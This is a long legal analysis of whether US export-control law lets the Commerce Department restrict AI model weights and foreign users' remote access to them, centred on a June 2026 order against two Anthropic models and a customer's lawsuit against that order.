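BIS had based its proxy on evidence that more computing power gives better performance "given a fixed model architecture," but developers change their designs and methods. As methods improve, an agency that relies on the threshold controls models by the computing power used to train them, when it wants to control them by their abilities.

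A compute threshold also cannot meaningfully distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. The two models differ only in their safeguards, so the count of training operations is essentially the same for both. The government's complaint in June was that a jailbreak had weakened this difference in safeguards, which no control on weights could have measured.

BIS said it would consider better measures as they appeared. A test of hacking ability, for example, would be closer to what worried officials in 2026. But an exporter can calculate the number of operations used in training, whereas a capability score depends on who runs the test, what tools they use and how hard they try. A capability test would therefore take away some of the certainty that makes a control list useful to exporters.

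### A rule that was never enforced

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Harvard Law Review, the administration's reason was that the rule had "stifled American innovation." The announcement alone did not repeal the rule. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS did not enforce the rule, but it stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

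The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in a regulation mainly about Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the changes that the Diffusion Rule had made and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. The regulation took effect on publication, scheduled for November 19.

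When Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the EAR still formally contained an entry for model weights, which the same administration had disowned a year earlier. Reviving it would have been awkward and would not have done what officials wanted, because the entry did not restrict online use and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. A private letter could cover both online use and those employees, at least on paper.

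With 4E091 gone, weights have no entry of their own. Most are presumably EAR99, so few exports of them need a license. BIS can still control them through the end-use and end-user rules in Part 744, as it did in June. It can also place a new item in the temporary 0Y521 series while it decides on a permanent classification, but it would again have to choose between software (0D521) and technology (0E521).

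An older entry, ECCN 4E001, probably does not cover the weights of a model that is good at hacking. It includes technology for developing "intrusion software," broadly meaning programs that get past a computer's defenses to take data or control. The weights of Mythos 5 could help someone write such a program, but the EAR define technology as information *necessary* for a task, and people have written intrusion software for decades without an AI model. The entry also exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, which are among the main reasons security companies want such models.

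### Published weights

An exporter does not need to classify weights that are already public. Under section 734.7 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), technology or software is not subject to the EAR once someone makes it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Posting a file on a public website is one of the listed ways to do this.

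Open-weight models are therefore generally outside the EAR. A foreign company can download one without an export license, and BIS cannot use the military-intelligence rule behind the June letter to stop it, because that rule applies only to items subject to the EAR. A model's status is less clear when the developer's license forbids certain uses or excludes very large competitors, as such licenses often do. Section 734.7 concerns restrictions on passing the material on, so a ban on particular uses probably does not matter, but a condition that limits who may receive copies might.

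The government also has the most reason to act at publication, because no later order can recall the copies. Suppose BIS sends a developer an is-informed letter the day before the developer plans to post its weights. The weights are still private and subject to the EAR, so the letter can require a license to send them abroad. Under the text of the EAR, the weights are no longer subject to the regulations once they are on a public website. That text seems to favor the developer, but a company that could face criminal penalties might not want to rely on it.

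BIS could change this by amending the regulation, and it has already made exceptions for other kinds of files. Certain encryption software remains subject to the EAR after publication, as do files ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun or its frame. The gun exception is the closer parallel because weights are ready to use in much the same way. In January 2025, however, the agency decided that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks "for now." It mentioned small research groups that study AI safety and companies that build translation tools. At the time, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

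#### Can a closed commercial model count as published?

Harvard Law Review suggests that section 734.7 gave Anthropic a "plausible out" in June, because the section exempts widely disseminated software. Fable 5 was on sale to the general public, and the regulation counts subscriptions as a way to publish if they are available without restriction to anyone who wants to obtain or buy the information.

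This argument fails for the weights. Anthropic keeps them as a trade secret and never gave them to subscribers, and offering the public access to a model does not publish its weights. The argument is even weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations.

If the government claims that using a model online reveals its technology to the user, Anthropic could reply that it had offered to reveal the same technology to any member of the public who paid, so whatever subscribers learned about the model was already published. The government would then have to argue that a subscription reveals enough to be an export without amounting to publication. It could point to Anthropic's terms of service, which limit who may subscribe and what they may do with the answers. Those limits might be enough to defeat Anthropic's claim, but the government would first have to show that online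 use is an export.

### Encryption and code as speech

The United States has tried to control software exports before. In the early 1990s, it treated strong encryption programs as munitions, and exporting one required a license from the State Department. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper about it. Officials told him that he needed a license to do so, and he sued.

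In 1996, a federal district judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. Later that year, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list, and the plaintiff then challenged the new rules. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel found that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that applicants had no firm deadline for a final answer, and that courts could not properly review a refusal. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it never became binding precedent.

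Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but required a license to export the same code electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. But it added that code also performs functions, and that courts must consider this when weighing the government's reasons for regulating code. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

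The government relaxed the rules before either case reached a final decision. From January 2000, people could post encryption source code on the internet without a license if they notified the government, and since 2021 they have had to notify it only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. Bureau of Industry and Security regulations still exclude a printed book of encryption source code from the EAR, but not an electronic copy, unless the publisher meets the conditions for public release.

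The surviving rules show how BIS can write a definition for one kind of digital item when the general ones fit badly. For encryption software, BIS extended "export" to cover object code, the version of a program that machines run, as well as source code. The definition also includes putting the program where people abroad can download it, unless the provider takes adequate precautions. BIS dropped the general test of the recipient's nationality, so a transfer to a foreigner inside the United States counts only if the recipient is a foreign country's embassy or affiliate. BIS could write a similar definition for weights, which would settle whether they are object code without ending the French engineer's access to them.

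The constitutional lessons are harder to apply to weights. Like source code, weights can be copied at almost no cost, modified by further training, and built on by others. Researchers also examine them to learn how models work, so they do convey ideas between specialists. But no person writes them, and specialists can't understand them by reading them directly, as they could with Bernstein's program. In this respect, weights are closer to object code, and the *Bernstein* panel did not decide whether object code had the same protection as source code.

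The government has long defended its encryption controls by saying that they apply to a program "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value," words that still appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's control list. This defense seems stronger for weights, since most people who download a model want to run it, not read it. Under the approach in *Junger*, a court could accept that weights have some First Amendment protection and still uphold a narrow control that addressed a serious danger. The objections in *Bernstein* to open-ended discretion and weak judicial review would still apply, because licensing under ECRA has both features.

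These cases would help a developer of open-weight models more than Anthropic. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their code and needed the government's permission. A developer who wants to post weights for other researchers is in a similar position. A company that keeps its weights secret is not trying to communicate through them, so it would have to base a free-speech claim on the model's answers or on its customers' right to receive them.

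## Is using a model over the internet an export?

For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told cloud companies that letting customers use software on the provider's servers was not an export. The June 12 letter nonetheless required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person this kind of access to its models.

Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company argued, among other grounds, that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Most of the order's effect depended on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because a control on the weights alone would not have stopped foreign customers from using the models.

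### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS has issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing, each in reply to a company that asked how the rules applied to its business.

The first company asked about renting out computing power. BIS (2009) replied that this service is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The EAR would apply if the provider sent the customer controlled software to install or unpublished technical instructions. BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. A company following this advice would have had little reason to collect the information that Anthropic lacked in June.

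In 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud company does not make a deemed export by letting its foreign technicians see customers' controlled files, because the company is not the exporter of those files. Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that anyone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, even if they are not an exporter in the ordinary sense. He seems to be right, but even if he is wrong, BIS's opinion is of limited use to an AI developer because it covers only customers' files, as deButts notes in *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* (2014). A foreign employee's access to other controlled technology, such as the company's own, can still require a license.

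The third opinion is the closest to the AI case. A company asked BIS about applications that customers use in the cloud without downloading them. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS answered that "there is no export of software," because the foreign user only sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. BIS found no basis for requiring a license, even though the question specifically included controlled encryption software and foreign government users.

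But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context." This statement is more useful for arguing that the model's answers are exports than that its weights are. A government lawyer could argue that the 2014 opinion doesn't settle whether remote use exports the weights, since weights are more likely to count as technology than as software. That argument seems weak because BIS reasoned that the program stayed on the server, and the weights stay there too.

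Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes the opinions as specific to their facts and never intended as a complete set of rules for the cloud. In the 2009 case, customers supplied the data and the provider could not see what they were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model itself and screens the requests. Even so, companies have relied on the opinions for more than a decade, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026.

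BIS also addressed access in a regulation, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which says that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it does not reveal any technology or software. Some commenters wanted the definition of release to say "actually" reveal, but BIS thought the meaning was already clear.

In the same document, BIS said that the EAR "do not control services as such," with two exceptions. One concerns servicing items involved in a violation. The other restricts Americans from doing work they know will directly help certain missile, chemical weapons or biological weapons projects. BIS had told the cloud company in 2009 that this restriction applied to it. An AI developer that knows its model is helping a foreign weapons project may therefore need a license even if it exports nothing. In June, Commerce relied on other powers.

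### Does access release the model?

The best argument that remote use counts as an export is that people want a model's weights in order to run them, and a remote user gets that benefit without ever having the file. The definition of release suits blueprints better than weights, because an engineer can get most of what a blueprint offers by studying it.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* made a similar point about the 2014 opinion, arguing that someone who uses Photoshop on an American server uses it just as if it were installed at home. Likewise, if a hacker in Toronto can get Mythos 5 to find a way into a bank's computers, the harm to the bank is the same wherever the weights are.

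Commerce could also point to the words "otherwise transferring" in the definition of a deemed export. BIS kept them in 2016 to show that releases are only one kind of transfer. Perhaps letting someone use a model is another kind, even if it reveals nothing.

Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange of a prompt and an answer as a release, since the exchange reveals none of the model's technology. The word "transferring" also gives little support for treating remote use as an export. A transfer normally means that something passes from one person to another, and BIS said in 2009 that this does not happen when a provider only rents out computing power.

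A provider can also end remote access, but it cannot take back weights that a user has downloaded. Anthropic could cut off its customers on June 12 because they depended on it for every answer.

So the functional argument is a good reason to consider changing the rules, but it is hard to find in the current ones. The underlying difficulty, as Hoefer (2026) describes it in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, is that export controls deal with separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a model on a server is continuously available to anyone with an account.

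### What distillation can extract

In distillation, a company sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The company never sees the stronger model's weights, but its own model may pick up some of the same abilities. The government might argue that if subscribers can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access amounts to giving them the model.

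Hoefer cites a report, based on a single source, that officials suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos and feared the group would distill or reverse-engineer the model.

The best public evidence came in September 2026, three months after the order, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests. CyberScoop reported that the companies had used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a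 supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

Ten billion tokens of answers would be one four-thousandth of the 40 trillion tokens in the earlier training example, so they cannot replace the original training. They could still be unusually valuable, because the company can choose prompts that bring out skills its own model lacks. The number of tokens a company took therefore does not measure how much its model improved. White House official Michael Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

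The evidence therefore supports the claim that access can transfer valuable abilities, but it does not show that access transfers the weights. The company ends up with a different model with its own weights.

One of Harvard Law Review's two replies to the distillation argument is that the possibility of distillation is only potential access, which BIS has excluded from the definition of release. This reply works well for ordinary subscribers, but less well for a company that has already collected millions of the model's answers.

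The other reply compares a model to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On this view, the possibility of distilling a model should not count for more. The comparison helps with a Canadian in San Francisco, but it does not settle the case of a Canadian in Toronto, because sending object code to Toronto is an export. For that case, a better reply seems to be that Anthropic never sends the model to Toronto in any form.

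If distillation counts as a release, a company that secretly distills Claude would be responsible for it under the reasoning BIS gave in 2016. BIS wrote that when a hacker breaks into a database and takes controlled technology, the hacker causes the release, and the person who put the technology there normally does not. A provider that knows what its customer intends has a weaker argument that it isn't responsible, and Anthropic has often warned publicly that foreign laboratories distill its models.

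Even so, being generally aware that some customers distill models is different from knowing that a particular customer will. The distillation argument would support an order against the six companies, or one that made Anthropic investigate accounts with suspicious patterns of use, but it only weakly supports an order that also covered a Canadian asking for help with a spreadsheet.

### Are some answers controlled technology?

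Under Rozenshtein's theory, a model's answer can be controlled technology, for example if it gives a Canadian the information necessary to build a hacking tool on the control list. BIS's 2014 remark that cloud use might involve an "export of technology" supports this theory. It does not seem to matter that a machine wrote the answer, because the definition of technology depends on what the information is for.

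Anthropic could try to rely on the 2009 opinion, in which BIS wrote that when customers export data produced on rented computers, the provider is not the exporter, because the customers receive the main benefit. But the provider in that opinion could not see what its customers were running. Anthropic's own model generates the answers, so a court could easily treat the two situations differently.

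Harvard Law Review makes a stronger objection, that the June letter identified neither a category of answers nor the controlled items that such answers might help someone build.

The essay also suggests that answers which do not exist yet are only "potential access." This argument is less convincing, because license requirements normally concern future exports, and BIS can require a license for a blueprint that nobody has drawn yet. But the theory does not easily explain why Anthropic should need a license for conversations that never produce any controlled technology.

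The government could reply that Anthropic cannot reliably separate the dangerous conversations from the rest. As Rozenshtein explains, Commerce would have to defend the ban as a precaution, arguing that the safeguards were not good enough. If the filters fail, cutting off foreign users is the only sure way to keep them from receiving controlled technology. This is probably the government's strongest argument, because it connects the jailbreak to something the EAR control.

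But it makes the order's legality depend on disputed facts. The government would have to show that foreigners could get past the filters, and that the answers they obtained would be controlled. Some of the most useful answers for security companies would not be controlled, because the control-list entry on intrusion software exempts vulnerability disclosure.

Mayer Brown suggests reading the letter more narrowly, as an attempt to address what these particular models can produce for attackers rather than a claim of jurisdiction over AI models in general. The outputs theory could support a rule with that aim. BIS would specify certain kinds of information, and developers would have to block them for foreign users or obtain a license. Foreign users could still use the model for other work, such as spreadsheets.

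### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS the power directly. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed the new version on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, according to Latham & Watkins. Mayer Brown still described the legislation as pending on June 30, 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

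The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House bill, would amend the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to cover a foreign person's use of an item through a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located." The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licenses for remote access, and unlicensed access would carry the same kinds of penalties as unlicensed exports.

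This approach would fit the June order much better than the current rules do. Weights on an American server are an item under US jurisdiction, and a Canadian who sends prompts to the server uses them from another location. No one would have to prove that the weights moved or that the user saw them.

The bill would also cover more people than one of its supporters suggested. In the debate (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner said it covered foreign persons of concern from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text has no such limit, so it would also cover people from other countries, such as Canada.

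#### Why critics cite a bill that has not passed

The House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. Lawler told the House that, under current law, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items." McCormick has said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models on American chips remotely. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law was insufficient.

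The bill's wording supports the same conclusion. The bill would add remote access, as a separate activity, to ECRA's lists of exports, reexports and in-country transfers. In one place, it would insert "or remote access" immediately after "the release." Its drafters evidently distinguished access from release.

A government lawyer could reasonably answer that legislatures sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and that one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Representative Gabe Amo, another supporter of the bill, said only that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. The sponsors were also thinking mainly about Chinese companies renting American chips, not about people using a chatbot. The bill therefore strengthens the critics' case but does not settle it. BIS's statements from 2009 to 2016 are better evidence because BIS wrote the definitions.

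The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS decided which items and users to cover. BIS could write a narrow rule for chips or a much broader one. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the risk each one addressed and its likely effect on the economy. The bill does not clearly require the same for a letter to a single company.

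### Remote access to chips: the November 2026 rule

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted one kind of remote access without waiting for the bill to pass. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been able to use them remotely in data centers outside China. The new rule targets this practice by controlling where the chips go and what the data centers do with them.

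Suppose a data center in Norway wants to buy American AI chips and rent them to a company headquartered in Beijing. The chip exporter now needs a license to ship the chips if it knows about the plan and the chips' combined computing power is large enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of that combined power. An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work between linked data centers.

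The rule also covers a data center that buys the chips for Norwegian customers and later finds a Chinese customer. The chips do not move, but changing their use counts as an in-country transfer. BIS gave data centers that were already providing this much computing power 90 days to get a license or face future export restrictions. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

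BIS's control applies to the hardware, which someone shipped abroad or put to a new use there, so BIS did not have to call the Chinese company's use of the chips an export. BIS also made claims in the rule about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

If Anthropic wanted to put its model weights in the Norwegian data center, BIS could make the export depend on who would be allowed to use them, as it can with the chips. This approach does not work for weights that stay on a server in Oregon, because there is no shipment to Norway, or transfer within it, to restrict. To restrict foreign users of that server, BIS would still have to show that access is an export, rely on the answers, or use a power that does not require an export.

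### A Canadian and an American

The table compares these readings in five situations. It assumes that BIS requires a license for every export of the model, as it did on June 12, and that weights count as technology. The Canadian is not a US permanent resident.

| What happens | BIS's traditional view | If access is a release | If some answers are technology | If the Remote Access Security Act becomes law |
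|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian downloads the weights in Toronto | Export | Export | Export | Export |
| A Canadian employee handles the weights in San Francisco | Deemed export | Deemed export | Deemed export | Deemed export |
| A Canadian prompts the model from Toronto | Not an export | Export | Export only if the answer contains controlled technology | Remote access, which BIS could restrict |
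| The same Canadian prompts it in San Francisco | Not an export | Deemed export | Deemed export only if the answer contains controlled technology | Remote access, if the server is somewhere else |
| A US citizen prompts it in San Francisco | Not an export | Not an export | Not an export | Not covered |

The readings disagree only about the Canadian's prompts. The distillation argument gives the same results as the "access is a release" column if the risk of distillation is enough. If someone must actually extract the model's abilities, the Canadian's prompts matter only when someone uses the answers to train another model.

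Under the outputs theory, whether an answer is an export can also depend on its form. A controlled hacking tool that Mythos 5 writes for the Canadian in San Francisco would be a deemed export if it is in source code, but not if it is in object code. Either version would be an export if it went to a user in Toronto.

If the American is in Toronto, an answer that contains controlled technology is an export, because sending technology out of the United States counts as one even when the recipient is American. The June letter covered destinations as well as people, so Anthropic would also have needed to know where its American users were.

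## Did the June 2026 order stay within the powers Congress gave?

The June 2026 order probably exceeded the powers Congress gave, at least in covering every foreign person in the world. Congress allowed the Commerce Department to impose license requirements by private letter, and the reported hacking abilities of Mythos 5 gave officials reason to worry. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two powers on June 12, and the order seems to have exceeded both. The first covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. The second concerns military intelligence services, mostly those of a short list of countries.

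Both problems would remain even if using a model over the internet counted as an export. No court has ruled on either, because Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, dropped its case after the order ended.

### Emerging technologies

In section 4817 of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), Congress dealt with important technologies that the existing controls might miss. The text, available from FindLaw, sets out two stages:

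1. The President runs a regular interagency process to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would hold back American work on it, and whether they would keep it from spreading. The process must "include a notice and comment period."
2. The Secretary of Commerce sets controls on "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)," which is the first stage. The Secretary can publish regulations or use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required."

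Lutnick cited the second stage, but there is no public sign that the government had finished the first stage for models like Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Commerce had at least started on AI in 2018, when it asked for public comments on 14 categories of technology, one of which was AI and machine learning. But according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Commerce called the list "representative" and said it was trying to find out whether the categories contained "specific emerging technologies" important to national security. The AI category was broad enough to include spam filters, so it did not identify models that are good at hacking. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 came closer because it specifically covered the weights of very large models, but the administration had rejected that rule a year before the June letter.

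The government could reply that the word "interim" exists for emergencies, since a comment period takes weeks or months and officials believed that a jailbreak was already available for a model on public sale. This is sensible policy, but it does not fit the statutory text, which treats interim controls as one way of controlling technology that the agencies have already identified. Under that reading, "interim" still has a purpose because it lets Commerce send letters after identifying a technology but before publishing a rule about it.

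Congress also gave instructions on how strict a control should be. The Secretary may set the level of control "in coordination with" the Secretaries of Defense and State and other agency heads, as appropriate. The Secretary must take into account which countries are already under restrictions, who might use the technology, and what they might use it for. The June 2026 order treated Canada the same as North Korea, so it shows little sign that the Secretary considered these factors.

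### Military intelligence

The other power comes from a regulation, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS added in a published rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). Paragraph (b) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to a military-intelligence use or user connected with China, Russia or the other listed countries.

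The definitions are narrow. A military-intelligence *user* is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Civilian spy agencies come under a neighboring section. A military-intelligence *use* means developing, operating, repairing or doing similar work on military items in support of such an organization. If the GRU used Mythos 5 to break into a Polish bank, that would probably not be a military-intelligence use. BIS would do better to rely on the user definition, which covers the GRU whatever it wants the model for.

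The government would point to diversion to explain how a rule about these organizations could justify a license requirement for a student in Toronto. A GRU officer can open an account in Warsaw or borrow one from a Polish company, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell. The regulation covers users from the listed countries "wherever located," so BIS can act even if no one logs in from Moscow. A license requirement limited to the listed countries would have been easy to evade.

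This argument is reasonable up to a point, but an intelligence officer can buy almost any popular product through a third country. If that were enough, BIS could use section 744.22 to require licenses for selling laptops to Canada, and the list of countries would limit nothing. "Every export of this product to anyone" also does not seem to describe *specific* exports, although a government lawyer could say that naming two models was specific enough.

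The procedure for getting a license supports the same conclusion. An applicant under section 744.22 must tell BIS everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. Those rules make sense for a suspected GRU front company. If Anthropic had applied for a license to serve a hospital in Toronto, it would have had no military-intelligence use or user to report, and BIS would still have presumed denial. The same presumption would have applied to Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the two models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

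The law firm Mayer Brown similarly thinks that the models' reported abilities give the finding of risk "a factual basis in public record," but that using that finding to justify a worldwide requirement is unprecedented.

### The case for the order

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein thought that Commerce had a "facially plausible" legal framework and that the Pentagon had lacked one when it tried to blacklist Anthropic a few months earlier. A government lawyer could add several arguments in support of Commerce's framework.

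Congress expected letters like this one, since it gave "informing a person" as an example of an interim control. It also seems to have expected that Commerce might control products already on the market. Under Section 4817, the Secretary "shall not be required" to demand licenses for certain sales of finished products a company generally offers its customers. That exception is optional, so it did not protect Fable 5. The EAR's definition of technology also mentions "models," though Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since at least 1996 and had nothing to do with AI.

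The facts also support the government's case. Anthropic itself had described Mythos 5 as better at hacking than all but the most skilled people, and judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about what a foreign intelligence service might do with such a tool.

The best argument for the order may rest on a provision that got less attention, ECRA's general power to require licenses by individual notice. That provision has no list of countries and no identification stage. If it is enough by itself to support the order, Lutnick at worst cited the wrong paragraphs, and Commerce could have quickly corrected the mistake with a new letter.

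But if Commerce can require a license for anything by sending a letter, the process in section 4817 has no purpose, because the Secretary could always skip it. Courts usually avoid reading one part of a statute in a way that makes another part pointless. They also normally judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. Lutnick's publicly known reasons were emerging technology and military intelligence.

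### What Congress asked, and what Kessler answered

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised many of these points within a week. In their June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick twelve questions and requested a reply by June 26. The closest thing to a public answer is the July testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

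| What the members asked | What officials have said since |
|---|---|
| Did Commerce go through the interagency and public process for emerging technologies? | Kessler said the letter had no interagency review and did not need one |
| What was the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk? | Kessler cited the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, which it has not published |
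| Who carried out the technical evaluations? | Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Did Commerce judge other models by the same standard? | An unnamed official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set |
| What would persuade Commerce to lift the order? | Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments on June 30 but gave no general criteria |
| Will other developers get such letters, or will there be a general rule? | Kessler expects more rules on releasing models, and called the President's June executive order the current framework |

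The members mistakenly cited section 4817(b)(2) for the identification process, which is in section 4817(a)(2). Subsection (b)(2) covers how strict a control should be.

Kessler told the committee that for is-informed letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for licenses, according to S&P Global (2026). That is a good answer for section 744.22, which lets BIS act alone, but a poor one for section 4817, because Congress made identifying technologies an interagency job and Kessler's reported answer did not address public comment.

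His position also leads to an odd result. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, so they would have had a say in whether one hospital in Toronto could use Fable 5, but they had no formal say in the order that required the hospital to get a license.

### What could a court review?

Most people who challenge a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but ECRA exempts export controls from most of it. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section, the exemption covers the APA's whole chapter on judicial review, though it doesn't apply to certain penalties. Thin evidence alone is therefore not enough to overturn an export order.

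This exemption leaves in place the comment period in section 4817, which Congress wrote into ECRA itself, but makes it hard to enforce. Anyone who asks a judge to enforce it has to claim that the Secretary acted beyond any legal authority, or *ultra vires*.

Such claims rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited them to cases where an agency acts entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. Skipping the identification stage may not meet that test, because Congress told the Secretary to control identified technologies but did not expressly prohibit controlling others. A court could therefore have rejected the challenge even if the order exceeded the law on its best reading.

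#### Broad powers and the tariff case

A challenger would probably also cite *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a February 2026 Supreme Court decision on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). That 1977 law lets the President regulate imports during a national emergency, but the Court held that it does not let the President impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic and political importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

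Congress gave Commerce power over exports, reexports and transfers, and Commerce read those words as allowing it to switch off a commercial AI service with hundreds of millions of users. The justices might not read "export" to cover remote access, since they did not read "regulate" to cover tariffs.

Tariffs, however, are taxes, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. ECRA authorizes license requirements, so the dispute here is about what Commerce applied the requirement to. Justice Kavanaugh has also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security and foreign policy, though he was in the minority in the tariff case. The case therefore seems more useful for challenging the claim that access is an export than for challenging the lack of a comment period.

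A claim that ECRA itself delegates too much of Congress's power would be even weaker. The Court has upheld very broad delegations for decades, and ECRA has a long statement of policy to guide the Secretary.

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. This helps challengers less than it otherwise would, because the Court based its ruling on the APA's chapter on judicial review, from which ECRA is exempt. Judges would probably still interpret ECRA for themselves, but the government would have an argument for some deference.

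#### Constitutional claims

The APA exemption does not prevent claims under the Constitution. Anthropic could have argued that the government violated due process by shutting down its product on 90 minutes' notice without saying what the threat was. The usual reply is that officials may act first and hear objections later in a real emergency, so the case would have depended on how urgent the jailbreak was. Anthropic could also have argued that the order punished it for its speech. It chose to negotiate instead of making either claim.

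### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. According to The Next Web, the company's complaint to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that falls behind its competitors during a suspension has difficulty catching up.

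MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion sought a preliminary injunction and claimed that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA. War on the Rocks cites the complaint's central claim that no law the government might invoke authorized the order. Legion presumably made this claim to stop the government from changing its legal basis during the case. ECRA's exemption from the APA would have been an obstacle to the APA claim almost immediately.

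Legion dropped its suit before a judge decided whether the order was lawful or whether its withdrawal made the case moot. Commerce had withdrawn the order a week after Legion sued. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, links the dismissal to the return of access.

Whether Legion could have continued depends on whether the challenged conduct could reasonably be expected to happen again. A defendant cannot normally end a lawsuit just by stopping the conduct, but the case does end if there is no such expectation. The D.C. Circuit (2007) applied this rule to a dispute between the State Department and U.S. Ordnance, an arms company, and found the case moot because the company could point to nothing that suggested a repetition.

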